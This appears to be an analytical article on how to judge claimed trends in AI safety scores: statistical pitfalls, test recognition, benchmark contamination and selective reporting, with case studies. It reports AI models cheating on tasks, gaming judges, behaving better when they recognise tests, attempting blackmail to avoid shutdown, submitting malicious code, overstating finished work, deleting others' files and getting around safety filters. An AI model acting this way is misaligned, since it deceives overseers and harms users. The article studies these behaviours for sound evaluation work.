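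$$d' = z(\text{refusal rate}) - z(\text{over-refusal rate})$$

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The first release has a *d′* of 1.28 + 1.88 = 3.16, and the last has 1.75 + 0.92 = 2.67, so the last one is worse at telling the prompts apart. If over-refusal had risen only to 8%, *d′* would have stayed at 3.16. That would be a purely stricter model, yet an equally weighted average would have risen by half a point. (The measure assumes that how harmful a prompt seems to the model follows a normal distribution, with the same spread for harmful and harmless prompts.)

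A rise in the Safety Index would not show whether a model handles bias or manipulation better, because the index deliberately omits these areas, where the right response is a matter of judgment. Artificial Analysis also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. Only a proprietary model's score can therefore improve because of a new classifier rather than a change to the model itself.

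### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*). Suppose every release misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and 5% of those it recognises as tests. If later releases recognise 70% of test scenarios, up from 10%, measured misbehaviour falls from 18.5% to 9.5%, even though the models behave the same as before in real use.

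During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less in the same scenario, but said more often that they were being tested. We can't tell from these results how much of the fall in attacks came from recognising the test.

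*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on Anthropic's models that shows how much this could matter. The experiment used a scenario built to tempt models into cheating on a task. In one version, the prompt began with a statement that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line (%) | Cheated with the line (%) |
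|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34 | 7 |

The improvement from one release to the next is 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. An evaluator whose scenarios were obviously tests might therefore report twice as much progress. These figures come from one scenario, which peralice chose because its results on earlier models were revealing, and the post calls the work "very tentative". On a wider set of such scenarios, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice judged that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did.

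Models' recognition that they are being tested seems to grow with training unrelated to safety, so it could plausibly produce false trends in safety scores. OpenAI found that reasoning about the test situation increased in o3 and newer models during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for OLMo-3, an open model, in which extending one stage of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the model mentioned being tested.

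Studies disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. The same paper cites Schoen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that such reasoning inflated Kimi K2.5's refusal rates on the FORTRESS benchmark. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted remarks about being evaluated into the reasoning of open-weight models and found little effect on benchmark results.

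The kind of test the model thinks it is taking also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates responses in which a model suspects a capability test from those in which it suspects a safety test. Refusals were more common in both groups than when the model mentioned no test. This correlation may not be causal, because prompts that look like tests may also be more obviously harmful.

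OpenAI has compared tests with real use directly and found the opposite gap. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied AI agents that ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models handled these less well in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. This may explain why the added line, which mentioned both the test and what it measured, had such an effect on Fable 5.2.

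A gap in this direction means that the evaluations understate how well the agents behave, but it can still create a false trend. Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. If newer models guess the purpose better, their evaluation scores will rise towards their scores in real use, even if they behave no better in real use than older models did.

Evaluators can estimate how much of a trend could be explained by models recognising the test. They multiply the change in the share of responses in which the model recognises the test by the effect of recognition on the score. In the invented series, refusals rose by 6 points. If recognition went from 10% to 30% of responses and raised refusals by 5 points when it occurred, it would account for 1 of those 6 points. If the effect were 10 points, recognition would have to increase by 60 percentage points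 to explain the whole rise.

That estimate is too low if models recognise tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored better on safety benchmarks without writing anything about being tested.

IRT offers another check, but it is less useful for trends. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Giving this instruction with every prompt raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 on the log-odds scale, enough to lift the probability of refusal from 90% to 98% on a prompt with a discrimination of 1. The researchers then looked for unlikely patterns of answers, such as passing hard prompts while failing easy ones. This caught at least 80% of the cases in which a model was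 cautious on only some prompts, but just 35% of those in which it was cautious on all of them.

Comparing each model's ability with its own past estimate caught most of the remaining cases. This works for one model over time, but across releases it can't distinguish caution during testing from real improvement, because a safer release will also score above its predecessor.

When models may recognise tests, the most direct remedy is to score their behaviour outside tests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents real conversations as a complement to artificial prompts, partly because models may recognise artificial prompts as tests. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluations and real use. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) discusses evaluation awareness in the section on fixed evaluations, and also covers monitoring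 models during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing. If a score improves on the fixed evaluations but not in monitored use, one of the first explanations to check is that the model recognises the evaluations as tests.

### Training on the test

Developers are supposed to train models to refuse harmful requests, so a rise in refusals after such training is not suspicious in itself. The score becomes misleading when the training improves behaviour on the test more than on other requests of the same kind. A developer can cause this deliberately, by repeatedly adjusting a model until its score on a particular benchmark rises, or accidentally, by training on internet text that includes public benchmarks.

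To check whether a gain extends beyond the public prompts, evaluators can write new prompts of the same kind, keep them private, and give them to both old and new releases. Suppose the first release refuses 90% of the public prompts and 90% of the new ones, while the last refuses 96% and 92%. Only 2 points of the 6-point gain carry over to prompts that the developer can't have seen. The first release must be tested on the new prompts too, because otherwise the last release's lower score on them could just mean that they are harder.

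An evaluator who tests a commercial model on private prompts reveals them to its developer and has to trust that they won't end up in training data. Writing new prompts for each release avoids this risk but changes the test every time, so the evaluator should also run each new set on at least one earlier release.

A model can also learn to satisfy the judge. AdvBench's standard judge looks for set phrases, so a model trained against it could learn to apologise first and then provide the harmful information, which would raise its measured refusal rate. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI treats exploiting a scorer in this way as *reward hacking* and asks evaluators to explain how they checked for it. People or a different judge could expose the problem by relabelling a sample of responses from old and new releases.

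### A changing mix of developers

In a chart of the whole market, the average safety score can rise because the mix of developers changes, which can't happen in a chart of a single developer's models. Suppose developer A's models always score 90 and developer B's always score 70. If the chart has two models from A and eight from B in the first year, the average is 74. If it has eight from A and two from B in the second year, the average rises 12 points to 86, although neither developer has improved.

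Across the 20 individual models, the correlation between score and year has an r² of 0.36 and a p-value of about 0.005. A change in the mix of developers can also hide progress. If each developer's scores rose by 2 points but the higher-scoring developer went from eight models to two, the average would fall from 86 to 76.

Dark Reading, a cybersecurity news site, made this point in December 2025 about a chart of many developers' scores on Phare, Giskard's safety benchmark. The scores came from the benchmark's second version, which Berenstein introduced that month. That version added reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the type of model on the chart may have changed along with the mix of developers.

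To remove the effect, we can give each developer its own starting height and estimate one common slope:

$$\text{score} = a_{\text{developer}} + b \times \text{date} + \text{noise}$$

In the example with two developers, *b* is exactly zero. Only developers with models from different dates contribute to the slope. Model size needs to be controlled for in the same way if a chart has mostly small models at one end and flagships at the other.

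Whether the change in mix makes the trend misleading depends on the claim. In the example, someone who picks a model at random does get a better one, on average, in the second year. The only error would be to conclude that developers have learned to make safer models. For a claim about the models people actually use, the average should be weighted by use, but few public charts have the data for this.

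### Selected releases, dates and metrics

A chart of safety scores across releases includes only the models that developers chose to release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. A chart of OpenAI's releases therefore leaves out a model that did badly on those tests.

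In the extreme case, this kind of selection can create a perfect upward trend even if a developer's candidate models aren't improving. Suppose the candidates' scores vary at random, and the developer releases a candidate only if it scores higher than the previous release. After five releases, the Mann–Kendall test gives p = 0.017. Reaching five releases would usually take many candidates, since among 83 random ones only five on average set a new record, counting the first. But developers test many versions of a model during training, and a less strict release rule would also bias the slope upward.

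If the candidates' scores reflect real differences, the released models are better on those prompts and users benefit, but the trend is still poor evidence that the developer's training is improving. If part of the difference is run noise, the developer has also selected lucky runs, and the scores will tend to fall when someone repeats the evaluation. Developers could address both problems by publishing new runs of each release and the scores of the candidates they rejected.

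The estimated trend also depends on where the series starts and ends. The invented series rises by 1.4 points per release overall. Starting at the third release, where the score dipped, gives a rise of 2.5 points per release, and stopping there gives 0.5. Plotting every available release makes it easy to check for this dependence.

The choice of metric gives the most room for selection. Suppose a developer tracks 20 independent metrics, none of which has a trend. The chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is

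$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Half of such false trends point upwards, so the chance of at least one significant "improvement" is 40%. A developer could report only that metric in a launch announcement, and the numbers would be accurate even though the trend was false.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 metrics, a trend would need a p-value below 0.0025 to count as significant, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. But the correction is close to useless for a short series. With five releases, *t* would have to exceed 9.5 instead of 3.18, so r² would have to be at least about 0.97. The chance of detecting the trend in our standard example, 1.4 points per release with four runs each, would drop from 54% to about 5%.

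Two other, less strict procedures start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. *Holm's method* compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. It gives the same protection as Bonferroni's correction. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × *k*/20, then declares the largest p-value that passes, and all smaller ones, significant.

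Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. Under Holm's method, only the first is significant, because 0.004 is above the second threshold of 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the first three are significant, because they fall below their thresholds of 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075. Benjamini–Hochberg suits an evaluator who is looking for trends to follow up and can tolerate a few false ones.

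Safety metrics are rarely independent, which lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If 20 metrics measured only three distinct things, each perfectly, the chance would be 14% instead of 64%. But when chance raises one metric in a related group, the others rise too. A developer might then announce progress on six benchmarks even though several of them measure nearly the same thing, as the close agreement between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench suggests.

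Choosing one main metric in advance avoids the need for a correction. Readers can verify that choice if the evaluator publishes the plan before seeing the results, which is called *pre-registration*. RefusalBench did this for its comparison of three Claude Opus releases. For a trend, the plan should specify the prompt set, judge and settings, the first release in the series, the scale, whether to use release order or date, and the test. It should also commit the evaluator to reporting the result, whatever it is.

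Evaluators can't pre-register an analysis of scores they have already seen, and most safety trends involve old releases with published results. An evaluator who has found a trend in five releases can still publish an analysis plan now and apply it to the sixth and later releases.

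## What published claims of improvement show

Six questions catch most of the problems in a claim that newer models are safer:

1. Did every release take the same test, with the same prompts, judge and settings?
2. Did the evaluator run each release more than once?
3. How many releases are there? Five is about the minimum for a trend.
4. Does the claim include a slope with a confidence interval, or only a difference between scores?
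5. Did the evaluator also measure over-refusal?
6. What rule determined which releases to include?

Published claims rarely answer the fourth question. Giskard's Phare charts come closer than most because they show a trend line and an r², but they don't show a standard error.

### Anthropic's automated audits

*Alignment is not solved*, by Anthropic alignment researcher Jan Leike, bases its claim of progress mainly on automated audits. An auditing model is given a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model under test can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make the tested model misbehave. A separate judge model scores the conversation. Leike reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) was "a lot more aligned" than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (both May 2025), and that Opus 4.5 (November 2025) was better still.

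Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, released in August, describes how the audit worked partway through this period. An auditor built on Opus 4 used 290 scenario descriptions to hold 1,160 conversations with each of Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Each conversation was scored from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, including deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic plotted the average scores with 95% intervals.

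The clearest change was in cooperation with serious misuse. The share of conversations that scored above 5 fell by about 25% from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. If all the conversations were independent, a fall of that size would be statistically significant only if Opus 4 had scored above 5 in at least 9% of them. There were four conversations per scenario on average. If those four always turned out alike, each model would have only 290 independent results, and the threshold would be about 28%. (Both figures ignore the precision gained by giving the two models the same scenarios.)

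Scores are comparable within one system card but may not be across cards. Anthropic had slightly changed the criteria since May, and it warned readers not to rely on absolute scores because they depend heavily on the mix of scenarios.

Leike's comparison covers four models with three release dates. If the scores were in random order, there would be a 1 in 12 chance that the two May models would do worst, Sonnet 4.5 better and Opus 4.5 best. Including the reverse pattern gives p = 0.17. The comparison can therefore show that these models differ, but it has too few models to establish a trend in Anthropic's process. It also leaves out Opus 4.1, which the August audit found very similar to Opus 4.

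Anthropic also uses the audits to decide what to fix, which is sensible but means that the score partly measures how well the developer has trained against its own test. Agentic misalignment, which includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown, is an example. In August, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 both attempted blackmail at high rates in a simulated scenario, with no significant difference between them. Anthropic then created training data aimed at this problem, and Leike says the rate has been essentially zero since Sonnet 4.5. The change is large and useful, but it is a single step caused by a targeted intervention.

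Leike judged that test recognition played a "pretty minor" role in the better scores. The evidence is that Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, and the final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. If recognition had been the main cause of the improvement, removing the dataset should have made the scores worse. Leike did not extend this judgement to other companies' models.

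The audit scores kept improving in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, calls it the company's most aligned model to date on the automated audit, ahead of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic also monitored its own internal use of Opus 5 and found that fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it checked contained an attempt to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service. The rate for Mythos 5 was similar, so Opus 5 did better on the audit but not clearly better in internal use. These results are compatible because the audits concentrate on extreme situations that rarely arise in ordinary work.

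### Two other opinions about the same period

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who researches alignment, agreed in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) that models were becoming more aligned as they became more capable. He wrote that this was true across multiple measures, including how well models follow their developers' written specifications. The graphs are "fake" because they show intuitions rather than data, so the checklist can't be applied to them and the essay is best read as an informed opinion.

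Barak's main point is that alignment is not improving fast enough to match the higher stakes. This could be true even if every safety score were rising. If a new release misbehaved in half as large a share of its tasks as the last one, but people gave it five times as many tasks, there would be 2.5 times as many incidents. Each might also do more damage if the tasks were more important.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, is much less favourable. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and the post draws mostly on its author's experience with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. On long tasks that were hard to check, the models often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. For example, when asked to reproduce a research paper and run further tests, Opus 4.5 often skipped substantial parts without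 mentioning it. The author found both models considerably more misaligned than their system cards had suggested.

This evidence also does badly on the checklist, because the post has no fixed test, no count of failures and only two releases, and the author says the tasks were unusual in ways that made misbehaviour more common. But Redwood and Leike disagree less about the direction of change than the titles imply. The author says Opus 4.6 was significantly better than Opus 4.5 at completing its work, though the problem remained, and gives about a 70% chance that the problems described in the post will be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks.

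The disagreement is mostly about what the tests cover. An audit that tempts a model to help with weapons provides little evidence about whether the model will admit that a research project is unfinished. The post suggests that the gap comes partly from Anthropic overfitting to its own metrics and partly from the author's unusual tasks.

Redwood Research also describes a problem that could bias the trend. In the author's experience, AI reviewers often miss cheating unless they are told to look for it, and models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well. If a judge misses more of the overselling in each new release, the reported rate will fall even if behaviour hasn't changed, the same problem we saw with judges of refusals.

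### Why Anthropic's system cards don't form a series

Refusals are easier to count than misalignment, and Anthropic has published its harmless response rate for many releases. Five of these figures look like a series:

| Release | Harmless response rate (%) | When and how measured |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.27 | August 2025, beside Opus 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 98.76 | August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.78 | November 2025 |
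| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34 | 2026, without a system prompt |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67 | 2026, without a system prompt |

A line through them would fall by about 0.8 points per release, but we shouldn't test that slope, because the test changed between releases. Between the launch of Opus 4 and August 2025, Anthropic added policy areas and replaced a small subset of the prompts, and it ran the August test only in English. By November the test was nearly useless for measuring further progress, and *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* called it saturated at 99.78%. Other parts of the evaluation also changed, with the card for Opus 5 introducing a set of multi-turn election conversations and an updated test of influence campaigns.

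At face value, Opus 5 gave harmful responses about 17 times as often as Opus 4.5 (3.66% against 0.22%). But Anthropic described Opus 5's harmless response rate as high and its safeguards results as comparable to Opus 4.8's, so the increase more likely comes from a harder or different test than from a large drop in safety.

Over-refusal rates are also hard to compare. Opus 4.1's rate was 0.08% in August but 0.13% in the comparison published with Opus 4.5. The second figure equals the August result for the model's standard mode alone, so the two numbers may come from different settings.

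Comparisons within one card are much better evidence. In August, Anthropic gave Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 the same test, and harmful responses fell from 2.73% (±0.43 points) to 1.24% (±0.29 points). The drop of 1.49 points has a margin of error of √(0.43² + 0.29²), or 0.52, so the interval runs from about 1.0 to 2.0 points. Over-refusal was 0.05% for Opus 4 and 0.08% for Opus 4.1, a difference well within the margins of error. This is good evidence that Opus 4.1 refused harmful requests more reliably without becoming noticeably stricter on harmless ones. However, its average rate of reward hacking was unchanged, and it did slightly worse on some tests.

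Each card usually retests an earlier release, so adding up the differences would give a longer series, but the error would grow with each difference added. The sum of four independent differences, each with a standard error of 0.3 points, would have a standard error of 0.6. The differences would also not be comparable, because a one-point gain on an easy test is not equivalent to a one-point gain on a hard one.

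The 2026 comparisons between models don't suggest steady improvement in refusals. Fable 5.1 scored below Opus 5 when neither had a system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than for Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. When it worked as an agent without the safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. It also helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks, so some of the lost refusals may have resulted from being less strict overall.

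*GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes scores from OpenAI's system cards for one of the company's safety tests: 97.1% for GPT‑5.2 Thinking, 99.8% for GPT‑5.4 Thinking and 96.3% for GPT‑5.5. The failure rate fell from 2.9% to 0.2%, then rose to 3.7%. Comparing only the first two models would show a 14-fold improvement, while comparing only the last two would show an 18-fold deterioration. Across all three models, the slope of the scores is −0.4 points per release, with a p-value of 0.86.

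### The 40-fold rise in effort

The UK AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart (10 minutes versus more than 7 hours, as described earlier). The result applies only to certain categories of malicious request and comes from the models with the strongest safeguards. The Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and said its report was not meant to compare specific models or developers.

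The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the figure more generally, as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations". That wording suggests that one generation of models is typically 40 times as hard to attack as the last, which a comparison of two models can't establish.

The 40-fold figure is weak evidence about the pace of progress, because two points can't distinguish a trend from a single step. The later developer may have made one large improvement, such as adding a filter. The comparison therefore doesn't support a forecast that the effort will keep growing 40-fold every six months. At that rate it would double about every five weeks, and the next model would withstand an expert for around 280 hours.

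The comparison shows that strong safeguards can greatly slow an expert attacker. To show a trend, the Institute would need results for several more releases, tested under the same time limits by similarly skilled attackers, and a rule for including models with weak safeguards. Over-refusal also matters, because a filter that blocked every chemistry question would take a long time to defeat.

### Two generations of four model families

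In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Casey Ford, Madison Van Doren and Emily Dix of the data company Appen reported that newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic did worse than their older ones. They put 726 adversarial prompts to GPT‑4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Pixtral 12B and Qwen VL Plus, and later to GPT‑5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Half of the prompts were text only, and the other half presented the same requests with images. People then rated how harmful each response was, giving 82,256 ratings.

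The study used identical prompts in both phases, which is a strength. But the attack success rates in its results section don't match those in its appendix. For GPT‑4o, the results section gives 6.7% on multimodal prompts and 4.3% on text, while the appendix gives 9% and 30%. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the results section puts both rates below 3%, but the appendix gives 5% and 12%.

The changes between generations depend on which rates we use:

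| Comparison | Change stated in the study (points) | Using the appendix (points) | Using the results section (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, multimodal prompts | +18 | +18 | +21 |
| GPT, text-only prompts | −4 | −4 | +22 |
| GPT, all prompts | +8 | +8 | +21 |
| Claude, all prompts | +10 | +10 | at least +16 |
| Pixtral, all prompts | −7 | −7 | about −12 |
| Qwen, all prompts | −5 | −5 | about 0 |

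The appendix figures are probably the correct ones. They match all the stated changes and the average first-phase rates in the results section, which are 31% for multimodal prompts and 35% for text. The individual rates printed beside those averages would average at most 29% and 26%. The discrepancy matters most for GPT on text-only prompts, where one set of figures shows a slight improvement and the other a large deterioration.

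Each model answered each prompt only once, but with 726 prompts, the standard error of the 8-point change for GPT is still only about 2.2 points, or 3.1 if the two versions of each request always got the same result.

The raters are a bigger concern. There were 17 in the first phase and 12 in the second, and a stricter group would make the newer models look worse. The study's regression allows for differences between individual raters, and its standard errors show how much these matter. Comparisons between GPT‑4o and other first-phase models have standard errors of 0.06 to 0.07 on the log-odds scale, but comparisons with second-phase models have standard errors of about 0.24. The estimated standard deviation between raters is 0.60, so two separate groups of 17 and 12 would produce a standard error of

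$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2}{17} + \frac{0.60^2}{12}} \approx 0.23$$

Almost all of the uncertainty about the change between generations comes from having only 29 raters, even though they supplied 82,256 ratings. Treating each rating as independent would be the same mistake as counting repeated runs as extra releases.

The worse results on multimodal prompts remain after this adjustment. GPT and Claude worsen by an estimated 1.42 and 1.20 on the log-odds scale, each at least five standard errors. On text-only prompts, GPT improves by an estimated 0.73 and Claude worsens by only 0.23, about one standard error. These estimates are tentative because the regression did not fully converge, meaning that the software had not quite settled on a best fit. Having the second group rate a sample of the first group's responses would be a more direct check.

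The study included no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether the newer models struck a better balance between safety and usefulness. GPT‑5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused outright much less often than their predecessors, which may have made them more useful as well as easier to exploit. Some of the pairs are also loose matches. Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, and the Claude comparison skips Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The results are reasonable evidence that two newer models were more vulnerable to these multimodal prompts, but two generations are too few to show a trend in either company's models.

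### What HELM Safety can still distinguish

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, collected HELM Safety scores for one model from each of six developers. With one model each, the scores can't show whether any developer improved, but they do show which of the five tests still had room for improvement (a perfect score is 1).

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
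|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.40 (Grok 4) | 0.98 (GPT‑5) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.92 (Grok 4) | 1.00 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT‑5) |
| BBQ, a test of bias | 0.93 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 0.99 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.96 (Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1) | 1.00 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| XSTest, which checks for over-refusal | 0.95 (DeepSeek R1) | 0.99 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

HarmBench accounts for most of the differences between models' average scores. GPT‑5 averages 0.98 and Grok 4 averages 0.84, and about four fifths of that gap comes from HarmBench. The averages don't show that Grok 4 scored far worse than the other models on HarmBench but close to them on the remaining tests.

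Small differences on the other tests are weak evidence that one model is safer than another. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 prompts, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.97 corresponds to about three failures, compared with none for GPT‑5. McNemar's test gives p = 0.25 for three disagreements in the same direction and p = 0.008 for eight, the number of prompts Grok 4 failed.

A later GPT model could gain at most 2 points on HarmBench and nothing on SimpleSafetyTests, so HELM Safety is poorly suited to tracking further progress by the leading developers. A later Grok or DeepSeek model could still improve its scores by a lot.

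*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports "minimal improvement year over year" across the wider market in refusals on SOSBench-Chem, a set of hazardous chemistry questions. 30% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 25% refused fewer than 40%. A changing mix of developers may be hiding real progress. Showing stagnation would require an equivalence test for each developer's models.

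### Gray Swan's new tracker

The newest comparison across developers is *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 78 models and 17 benchmarks, but the tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse include only 54 of the models, and the reward-hacking test includes only 20. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

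The reward-hacking test in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. GPT‑6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a gap too large to be noise.

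Successive releases can already be compared in a few cases. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The interval for Opus 5.5, 1.2% to 7.8%, implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the standard error grows with the cheating rate as it would for simple counts, it is about 3 points for Opus 5. The 10-point fall is then about 2.9 times the standard error of the difference, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.004. Opus 5.5 probably cheats less than Opus 5 in these scenarios, even though it was slightly worse at refusing harmful requests in Anthropic's own tests.

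Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, so the apparent progress since an earlier generation could vary by more than 11 points depending on which model represents Gemini 4. Comparing any of them with Gemini 3.8 Flash would also risk mistaking a difference in model type for a difference between generations.

The tracker is better suited to measuring trends than most of the evidence above. Gray Swan says it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result, which makes selective reporting less likely. But the benchmarks can change. The changelog lists a version 2.0 of the prompt injection benchmark, and scores from different versions shouldn't go on the same trend line. Results from Gray Swan's public attack competitions are even less comparable over time, because both the attackers and their methods change.

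The headline misuse scores give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical misuse, that chance is 1.4% with GPT‑6.2 Astra and 5.7% with Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal notes that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so these figures understate what a persistent attacker could achieve. The scores also don't account for over-refusal.

The reward-hacking test covers 20 models from several developers, so few developers have enough releases for a slope test. The misuse tests are more promising because they cover 54 models. For any developer with five or more comparable releases among those models, an evaluator can calculate a slope and its interval from the published scores, after checking that the benchmark version and test conditions stayed the same.
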